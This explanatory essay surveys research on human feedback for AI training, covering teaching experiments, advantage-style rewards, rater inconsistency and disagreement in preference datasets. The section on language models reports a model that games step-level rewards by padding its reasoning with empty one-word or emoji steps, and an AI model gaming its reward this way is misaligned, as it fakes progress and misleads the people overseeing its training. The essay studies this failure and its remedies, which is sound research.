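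People taught all the algorithms to stay on the path. Those whose learner treated feedback as evidence were more likely to teach it to finish the route, while the maximisers tended to collect rewards along the path without going in. Yet people did not reduce their rewards for intermediate steps when teaching maximisers. In the first version, they gave slightly larger intermediate rewards to the maximisers that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting those rewards. A better strategy was to give a large reward for arriving and punish detours, which simulated teachers used to teach all six algorithms successfully.

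Trainers' failure to adapt over ten short game days does not by itself prove that they intended to communicate, since an inattentive trainer would also fail to adapt. The loops in the first experiment are better evidence, because people produced them before there was any behaviour to overlook. At the very least, the feedback people naturally give is unsafe to use with a learner that maximises it.

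### Praise for improvement

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) offer a possible explanation for the shrinking rewards in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people to train a virtual dog for three rounds and told them that earlier training had left it "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, bad dogs walked straight through the forbidden squares, alright dogs avoided them by an unnecessarily long detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

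On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response to the first step of that detour was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Although the step was identical each time, people rewarded it as progress in a bad dog and punished it in the others.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that human feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

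advantage = value of this action − average value of what the learner currently does in this situation

Suppose three moves are worth 1, 2 and 3. For a dog that almost always makes the worst move, the middle one has an advantage of +1. For a dog that almost always makes the best move, the middle one has an advantage of −1 and the best one an advantage of 0, so praise for a habit the dog has mastered fades away. (The previous section's "regret" is different, because it measures the distance from the best possible behaviour and ignores what this learner usually does.)

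The fit isn't exact. When an alright dog repeats its usual detour, the advantage is about zero, but people clearly punished it. They may have been judging the dog against the progress they expected after two rounds of training.

A learner that ignores this dependence can unlearn what it knows. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a small wheeled robot with an older algorithm, TAMER, which treats each reward as an estimate of what an action is worth. They used a burst of rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. One reward was less than the earlier burst, so it lowered the robot's estimate of what staying still was worth.

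Their own algorithm, COACH, responds to any positive feedback by making the robot repeat the behaviour more often. The robot learned five behaviours this way, each in under two minutes, although one of the researchers trained it. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is an advantage, and proved that a modified version converges.

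Star ratings for a chatbot could shift in the same way. An answer that earns five stars from people used to a clumsy model might earn three from people used to a good one, and a dataset that pooled the two would record a fall in quality that never happened. Pairwise comparisons largely avoid this. If a rater judges two answers, A and B, against the same expectation, it cancels out:

(value of A − expectation) − (value of B − expectation) = value of A − value of B

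### How much teaching to assume

A learner that treats behaviour as evidence must also decide whether the person is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal person, who does what she thinks is best, from a pedagogic one, who does whatever will be most informative. A robot can assume that it is watching either kind.

In one example, a robot watches someone cross a park and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts out 50% confident that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, its confidence falls to 33%. If it assumes the person is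 pedagogic, its confidence falls to zero, because a teacher would have taken the grass if it were allowed.

A wrong assumption about the human has worse effects for a pedagogic robot than for a literal one. If the person just happened to take the pavement and wasn't teaching, the pedagogic robot becomes certain of something that may be false, whereas a literal robot watching a teacher learns less than it could have.

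Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the pairs are:

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot;
2. pedagogic person, literal robot;
3. literal person, literal robot;
4. literal person, pedagogic robot.

The proof has three steps. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. A pedagogic person adapts her behaviour to a literal robot and does no worse than if she had stayed literal, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth.

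They then tried both robots on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people demonstrated routes across coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. Some people knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus for what it learned. The literal robot inferred the costs more accurately from people who were not teaching. It also did slightly better with people who were teaching, though not statistically significantly. Part of the reason is that only 70% of the teachers fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. But in simulations this mixture reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy only to 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

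This result doesn't contradict the dog experiments, because Milli and Dragan's literal robot treats what people do as evidence rather than as a reward to maximise. It does so without assuming that people acted to teach it. The data also come from demonstrations, so the result may not carry over to ratings and comparisons.

What a teacher chooses to convey also depends on how long the learner will be on its own. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compare instructions, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", with descriptions, such as "blue mushrooms are bad". They score an utterance by what it earns the listener now and later:

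usefulness = (1/H) × reward from the present choice + (1 − 1/H) × average reward from future choices

The horizon, H, is the number of choices the listener will make before getting more help. At H = 1, only the present patch of mushrooms matters, so an instruction is best. At H = 4, later choices get three quarters of the weight. An instruction is useless if the next patch doesn't have the mushroom it names, but a description of blue mushrooms applies to any patch that has them.

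Ninety-nine people playing the role of a mushroom guide behaved much as this predicts. Across 2,772 pieces of advice, they mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those who would go on to others. A listener could also infer the horizon from the advice, and one that did so earned 0.94 per future choice, compared with 0.79 for one that took the words literally. It did slightly better than a listener that knew the true horizon, presumably because people did not follow the theory perfectly.

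A pairwise comparison is closer to an instruction than to a description, and it is a poor instruction because the rater can only choose between the two answers she is given. Developers use her choice to train a model that will answer millions of other prompts. A rater who wanted to teach the model to answer those prompts well would want to describe what makes answers good, which a pairwise comparison doesn't let her do.

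### The circling dog in language models

RLHF uses both kinds of learner in turn. The reward model treats preference judgements as evidence, and the policy then maximises the reward model's scores. A chatbot usually gets one score for a complete answer, so it cannot collect more reward by repeating a loop of actions. Such loops become possible again when a model gets a score for each step of its reasoning.

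Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found a case much like that of the circling dog. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct final answer and further rewards from a model that scored each step. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. It then wrote steps that were just a single word or an emoji, and even these scored a little above zero. The scores added up to 146, but the model was less accurate than when it was trained with only the reward for correct answers.

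One of their remedies subtracts a threshold from every step's score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.2 gets −0.3, so adding steps can't raise the total. Another remedy rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, which keeps the total from growing with the number of steps. Both stabilised training. *Stop Summation* (2025) likewise attributes a model's habit of producing "thinking" steps instead of solutions to adding up step rewards. The step labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment came from an automatic procedure, so the failure shows how a maximiser responds to generous step rewards, whatever their source.

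*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that a policy trained with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point is not really a maximiser either. As the previous section explained, the ideal result of this training multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its score. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior belief and the score as the strength of the evidence. On this view, the policy updates on feedback, as the second dog does.

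The equivalence is exact, but it offers limited protection. The policy updates on the reward model's scores, so if the reward model overrates padding, padding counts as evidence of quality. Gao and colleagues' training objective included a penalty of this kind, but the model still filled its answers with empty steps. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that in practice explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early.

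### Whether raters are teaching anyone

The people in the dog experiments watched their pupil improve and knew that their feedback was meant for it. A rater comparing two anonymous answers may not know which model wrote them and may never see what that model writes after training.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) predicts that paid raters whom nobody monitors will save effort by choosing at random, even if they have no bad intentions. It models the company and the rater as employer and worker, whose interests differ. Milli and Dragan's proof, by contrast, relies on the person and the robot both gaining when the robot learns. The trained model's performance is also a late and noisy sign of any one rater's work, so even a rater who wanted to teach would get almost no information about whether she was succeeding.

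A rater's judgement, if it is a message at all, may be addressed to the developer. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can have. She may extend the developers' judgement to cases they have no time for, in which case she should answer as they would and they are free to overrule her. She may supply evidence, either as someone who knows the subject or as a respondent in a sort of poll. Or she may belong to a representative group with the authority to decide how the model should behave, which makes her choice more like a vote than a lesson. Coyne argues that the bare question "which output do you prefer?" need not be a request for evidence.

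The wording of a question can suggest what role the rater should take. A rater asked "Which best fits company policy?" may try to answer as the developers would, while one asked "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" may decide for herself.

Many raters, however, know that their choices train a model, and instructions about what counts as a good answer give them something to teach. A user who presses thumbs-down after a chatbot invents a reference may well hope that the chatbot will stop inventing them. Some raters might choose against their own preference to teach the model something, for example by rejecting the more useful of two answers because it opens with flattery. A learner that treated this choice as an ordinary preference judgement would underestimate how useful the rejected answer was.

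Treating every judgement as a lesson would be risky. If a rater picks an answer without thinking about its opening line, her choice gives no evidence about opening lines, but a learner that assumed she was teaching could still infer a rule about them. The Bradley-Terry model assumes only that people tend to choose the answer they value more. This is Milli and Dragan's literal person applied to a pair of answers. It seems the better default for anonymous comparisons, where the learner usually cannot tell the few raters who are teaching from the many who are getting through a queue.

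## Whether one rater's judgements are stable

A learner that treats a rater's choice between two answers as evidence of her values assumes that she values one more than the other. If she does, she should usually make the same choice when she sees the pair again a week later. Developers rarely show a rater the same pair twice, so most preference datasets can't be used to check this. Survey researchers and psychologists, however, have been asking people the same question twice for over sixty years.

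### Answers without opinions

Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions about government policy every two years. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people's answers changed so much that they looked random. Answers to a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business fitted a simple model in which a minority held a firm opinion and never changed it, while everyone else answered at random.

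Converse used the term non-attitudes for the answers of people who have no opinion on a question and respond as if tossing a coin. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that raters give such answers too. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the pattern of answers.

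### Preferences made on the spot

A person can also have a real reason for her answer that occurred to her only when she was asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in a 1995 review that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question draws their attention to. A different question might have brought a different reason to mind.

Some of the best evidence comes from gambling experiments. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 33% chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. People often chose the bet they were more likely to win but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize, a pattern called preference reversal. A common explanation is that naming a sum of money draws attention to the size of the prize.

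The wording of a question can have the same effect. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) described a disease that would kill 600 people and asked which of two programmes to adopt. When the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the first. Other people read that 400 would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it. Each person saw only one version, but the gap implies that at least half would have answered differently if they had seen the other.

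### One rater, two scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two datasets in which each person scored many similar items. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to language models and scored their answers from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

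Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people gave similar prompts similar scores in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They used a program to measure how close two prompts were in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. They then took pairs that the same person had scored and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of pairs were inconsistent in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% in PluriHarms (240 of 673). The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

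In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four classes:

| Class | Cases | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
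| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The neutral answer about West could seem either balanced or evasive, so a rater might score it differently depending on which reading occurred to her. It is much harder to explain why a rater would give a polite greeting 10 and then 100.

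### How much of this is instability

Both headline counts include pairs that a perfectly stable rater ought to score differently. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater had scored two different answers, nearly always to the same prompt, as with the two goldfish poems, and may have liked one better. In the paper's robustness checks, 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent at the same similarity of 0.9, a very different rate from the headline one. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the larger pool probably contains many more pairs of different answers.

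The 673 PluriHarms cases come from just seven pairs of prompts, and two prompts with a similarity of 0.7 can differ in meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that only three of the seven pairs were equivalent requests. In one of the other pairs, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps on its pupils. Their average harm scores were 28 and 51, and the raters were surely right to see a difference. Roughly two thirds of the 240 inconsistencies come from pairs in which the researchers expected one prompt to score higher.

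The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. Raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Even this pair wasn't perfectly equivalent, because the reworded version mentioned maximising power output, which might sound like an engineer's goal. Its average score was 15 points lower.

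The 44 cases with identical text avoid this problem, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the scores conflicted, so they can't show how often raters contradict themselves. The percentages in the table also depend on the researchers' own judgement. They classed a case as a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of any plausible preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like fell into that class. Each case is a pair of scores, so the three scores for "Hello" could account for three of the 44 cases.

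PRISM's interface could also explain conflicting scores. At the start of a conversation, raters scored up to four models' answers to the same prompt, so the same greeting might score higher when the other answers were worse. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, which gave raters who noticed this a reason to exaggerate. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what made an answer good, and they acknowledge that scoring on a slider adds some noise within each person's judgements.

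After the opening turn, raters scored two answers from the same model, so some of the identical texts may have appeared side by side. A rater who gave one copy 100 and the other 50 may just have been picking one of them. Four of the nine examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, the midpoint of a slider that showed no numbers, so some of these scores may come from raters who hardly moved the slider.

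### Strict raters and inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistency changes which prompts count as harmful. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected in a random selection of her scores

Raters with a ratio below the median scored prompts 13 points higher on average than the others. According to the paper, removing the most inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful or harmless in 18.6% of cases.

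The ratio doesn't measure whether a rater would repeat her scores. Li and colleagues wrote prompts to range from harmless to plainly harmful, so an attentive rater could give very different scores within a theme. A strict rater who gives 100 to every self-harm prompt, and low scores only to prompts about other things, has a ratio of zero for self-harm. A more lenient rater who gives the same self-harm prompts 20, 40, 60 and 80 has a higher ratio, even if she would give the same scores a week later. People who score nearly everything in a theme near 100 have little room to vary, which could explain why the "consistent" raters were also the harsher ones.

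Removing lenient raters would then move borderline prompts into the harmful category, and PluriHarms contains many borderline prompts by design. The figure of 18.6% also looks too high. The paper's appendix reports a simulation that drew five raters at a time and took the majority's verdict. Using only the half of raters with lower ratios flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the half with higher ratios flipped 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% is apparently the sum of these two rates, but they can't be added because each comes from removing a different half of the raters.

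### Asking again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a more direct test. People compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of these people judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

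These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they probably had firmer views than someone rating answers to strangers' questions. But moving from "slightly better" to the middle option, "about the same", counted as a change.

Leaving ties aside, a rater who picks answer A with probability p each time will give the same verdict twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.8 this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. We would therefore expect the retest result if everyone had an 80% tendency towards one answer in every pair. We would also expect it if people had firm opinions on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the other 64%, as in Converse's model. Telling these apart would take at least four judgements of each pair, because three would all match 52% of the time in both cases.

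People's judgements can be more stable when they aren't about preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two AI responses were, and their judgements were highly stable when they saw the same pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order.

### Asking in another way

A rater's judgements can conflict even within one sitting if the form of the question changes. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the original PRISM raters back to talk to four models at once. Afterwards, each rater ranked the four conversations, rated them on a slider and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model. The model they rated highest also came first in their ranking 69% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers. It was also the model they would pay most for 72% of the time. Because raters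 judged the same conversations in the same session, forgetting or a change of taste is unlikely to explain the conflicts.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an earlier study, found a much larger conflict. It collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct choices for 500 pairs of answers, and the two disagreed 58% of the time. The conflict is less serious than this figure suggests, partly because both methods allowed ties. If both answers got a 5, choosing either one counted as a disagreement. The ratings and choices for a pair may also have come from different people. Still, Bansal and colleagues noticed that raters gave higher ratings to answers packed with information but favoured accuracy when they compared two answers directly. As with the bets, the form of the question seems to have changed what people paid attention to.

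People seem more consistent about their general wishes. Kirk and colleagues showed the returning raters what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But people will also endorse things they only believe are their own. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain some of their choices. In 200 trials, the page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they objected in only 18.

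Choice blindness is psychologists' term for failing to notice that one's choice has been swapped, and often defending the option one rejected. One participant chose an answer that traced the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer as the participant's choice. That answer said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

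In 69 trials, people's explanations matched the answer they had really chosen, so they apparently remembered their reasons and either missed the swap or didn't report it. Another 71 explanations were too vague to classify. In 42 trials, or 21%, people defended the substituted answer by citing its content. We therefore can't conclude that 91% of the preferences were empty. Wu never asked anyone to choose again, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people would change their choice, but it does show that a rater's explanation is weak evidence that she held the preference she is explaining.

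### When a weak preference is enough

Suppose a rater prefers the joking goldfish poem on three days out of four. A defender of current practice can reply that she does have a preference, just a weak one. Economists and psychologists describe such choices with random-utility models, in which each option has a steady average value to a person, plus a random amount that changes every time she chooses. One of these, the Bradley-Terry model, converts her 75% tendency into a score gap of 1.10. On this view, a rater's average is informative even if her individual choices are inconsistent.

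Pooling many judgements averages out most of their randomness. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected comparisons of different ways to place advertisements in chatbots' answers, repeatedly split the judgements into random halves, and estimated people's preferences from each half. The reliability of these estimates was about 0.97, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that better noise models could account for some of the inconsistency, but they argue that a non-attitude carries no information and so should be treated differently from a weak preference. This distinction matters less than it might seem for pairwise comparisons, because a rater who has no opinion and picks at random is equally likely to choose either answer, and the right score gap for her is zero. Her choices waste money and pull the learned gaps towards zero, but they don't favour either answer.

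The reply fails when the way of asking pushes people's choices in one direction. If 72% of people choose an option under one wording and 22% under another, they have no single tendency for a score to represent. Ten thousand more judgements under the first wording would only make the estimate of the 72% more precise. Random halves of those judgements would agree almost perfectly because both used the same wording, so high reliability would not reveal the problem. Preference reversals cause the same problem. If people choose one answer but rate the other higher, no pair of scores can fit both judgements, and the developer has to decide which to believe.

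Raters without opinions can also do more harm than random choices would if they all use the same cue. Developers can cancel out a habit of picking the left-hand answer by randomly swapping the positions, but this doesn't work for a habit of picking the longer answer, because swapping positions doesn't change which answer is longer.

A weak preference is also of limited use when a model has to learn what one person wants. If she prefers one of two answers but chooses it only 75% of the time, a single choice will indicate the wrong one a quarter of the time. She would have to choose one answer three more times than the other before it was about 96% likely to be the one she prefers. Pooling her choices with other people's would reduce the noise, but the result would describe the group's preferences rather than hers.

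Developers could cheaply check how stable their raters' judgements are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between repeats. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget for 10,000 judgements. Rewording some questions would help reveal framing effects. Neither check would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while her colleagues take it to mean "emotionally supportive", because her answers would be consistent.

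## Why raters disagree with each other

Two raters can disagree even if each always gives the same verdict on the same pair of answers. One might always prefer a goldfish poem with a joke, while the other always prefers one with regular rhymes. Researchers measure how often raters disagree by giving several people the same items and comparing their verdicts.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters agree. It makes raters look better than they are, because two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

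kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each choose answer A half the time and agree on 73% of pairs. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose A on 25% of pairs and both would choose B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

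We can't tell from the figure whether the raters have firm opinions on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, or lean the same way on all of them. The same is true when one rater judges the same pairs repeatedly.

Kappa can also be low when raters hardly ever disagree. On one question in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use remembered preferences, two raters gave the same verdict 97.75% of the time. Both approved almost everything, so they would have agreed 97.77% of the time by chance. Kappa was −0.01 because they didn't agree on which few cases to reject.

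Other statistics extend the idea. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more raters, Krippendorff's alpha works when each rater saw only some of the items, and weighted kappa counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend these kinds of statistics instead of raw percentages.

### Agreement rates since 2019

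*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes early RLHF experiments in which raters picked the best of four texts. A rater and a researcher made the same choice 44% of the time when judging positive sentiment and 38% of the time when judging summaries, compared with about 25% by chance. For its next project on summaries, OpenAI gave raters detailed instructions, feedback and a way to ask questions. These raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between two summaries, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

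*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) estimates a slightly lower rate, 73%, for all the comparisons used to train its reward model. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Discussion may have corrected mistakes, or some researchers may have given way.

OpenAI's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time in 2022, after a screening that favoured people who agreed with the researchers. A second group, hired without the screening, agreed 77% of the time. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a lower figure, 63%, for Anthropic's raters in the same period.

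Recent rates are no higher, even among experts. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43. Kappa was higher for reports on law (0.50) than on the arts (0.35). A model trained on these labels could agree with the experts more than 71.4% of the time, although the paper calls that figure a practical upper bound. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and nearly all the others split two to one, so a model that always chose the majority's favourite would match about 86% of the individual verdicts.

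Agreement between raters seems to depend more on what they judge than on how expert they are. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three people compared chatbots' emotional intelligence, and pairs of raters agreed only 58% of the time on average, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.23. Two experts who rated chatbots' emotional support for *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had a kappa of 0.80 on the criterion "Soothe" but 0.40 on "Endorse", though each is based on only 60 answers. Raters for *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used an explicit four-part comparison protocol and reached kappas of 0.67 to 0.77.

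### Looking for the causes

A rater may disagree with her colleagues because she misread an answer or clicked the wrong button. The prompt may be ambiguous, so that each answer suits a different reading of it. Raters may also understand the criterion differently, or understand it the same way but have different tastes or values. A developer would want to correct a misclick but might want a model to learn about a difference in values.

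Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for these causes in two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer for helpfulness, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. Raters favoured different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding cases where every preference was slight. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

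| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| False statements or other faults in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
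| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database program. One answer described the program in the first person, while the other imitated its command line. Another prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters disagreed on whether to prefer a 356-word answer or a 53-word one.

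Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this. The table lists faults in the answers but has no category for careless raters. The researchers also inferred the causes from the texts, and someone looking for a difference in length or format will find one in most pairs. When three of them independently labelled the causes, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6. Most of the disagreements therefore have a plausible cause other than carelessness, but it may not be the actual cause.

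In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested the causes more directly by changing the task. They took 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 people on a graduate computer science course. Two people judged each pair. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a separate time, chose the better answer and said how much better it was. The researchers asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

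Neither format produced clearly better agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons. But people disagreed about different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the items with the largest disagreements in each format and found an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous regardless of format, and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

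An overlap of 0.25 is more than the 0.1 or so expected by chance, so some items probably were harder than others. The low overlap fits less well with the idea that most disagreement comes from settled tastes. The same two people judged each item both times, so if one liked long answers and the other short ones, they should have disagreed about the same items in both formats. Each person's ratings matched their own choices only 60% of the time, about as often as two different people's choices matched each other (59%). Since nobody repeated a task in the same format, the study can't show how much of this inconsistency came from the format and how much from people changing their minds.

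### One word, several questions

Raters can also disagree because they interpret the question differently, even if each would make the same choice again a week later. For example, a user might tell a chatbot that her landlord has ignored a broken boiler for a month. One answer explains the law, another offers sympathy, and a third includes a draft letter to the landlord. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will pick the first, one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive will pick the second, and one who takes it to mean actionable will pick the third.

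Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these three senses of "helpful" and call the problem measurement non-invariance. The term comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and means that one question measures different things in different groups of people. If 60% of raters choose the explanation of the law, that doesn't show that they value information more than the others do, because the others may value it just as much but have read the question as being about sympathy.

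Ghafouri and colleagues suggest three ways to detect the problem:

- **Differential item functioning.** Researchers compare people from two groups who have the same overall level of whatever a test measures, and look for items they still answer differently. With preference judgements, two groups might agree about most pairs but regularly split when a warm answer competes with an informative one.
- **Factor analysis.** Researchers check whether the same qualities go together in each group. Ratings of helpfulness might rise with ratings of warmth in one group and with the amount of information in another.
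- **Interviews.** Researchers ask raters what they took the criterion to mean.

The first two methods need each rater to judge many items, and even a clear pattern can be hard to interpret. A rater who thinks "helpful" means informative would make the same choices as one who thinks information is what matters most in a helpful answer. The difference matters because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a developer should improve the question if raters read it differently, but might personalise the model if their values differ. One test is to tell two raters who disagree which sense of the word to use. If they then agree and neither objects, they had probably understood the word differently.

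Some developers have found that their criteria caused disagreement. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduces a safety dataset, reports that the team had to discard much of its early data because researchers and raters disagreed about what made an answer harmless. The team blamed overly simple criteria, and agreement in its quality checks rose by about 15% after it replaced them. Clearer criteria can still be hard to apply. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that raters could struggle to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

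### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) combined ratings with interviews. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing them, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm.

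Raters agreed poorly on every criterion. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. Raters disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

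The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clear a response was about the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 92% of responses a 2. Of the 170 responses that Rater A scored 4, Rater C gave 163 a 2. In the interviews, Rater C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

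Jafari and colleagues describe this as a conflict of values that no better rubric could resolve. Rater C had a reason for the strict standard, since a chatbot can't know how isolated its user is or whom she could turn to. But the scores could also differ because the two psychiatrists read the same criterion differently. If the rubric had said whether an explicit reminder was necessary, they could have given the same scores and still disagreed about whether chatbots should give reminders. The criteria apparently did not mean the same thing to all three raters, since the correlation between empathy and boundaries scores was 0.90 for Rater B, 0.40 for Rater A and 0.05 for Rater C.

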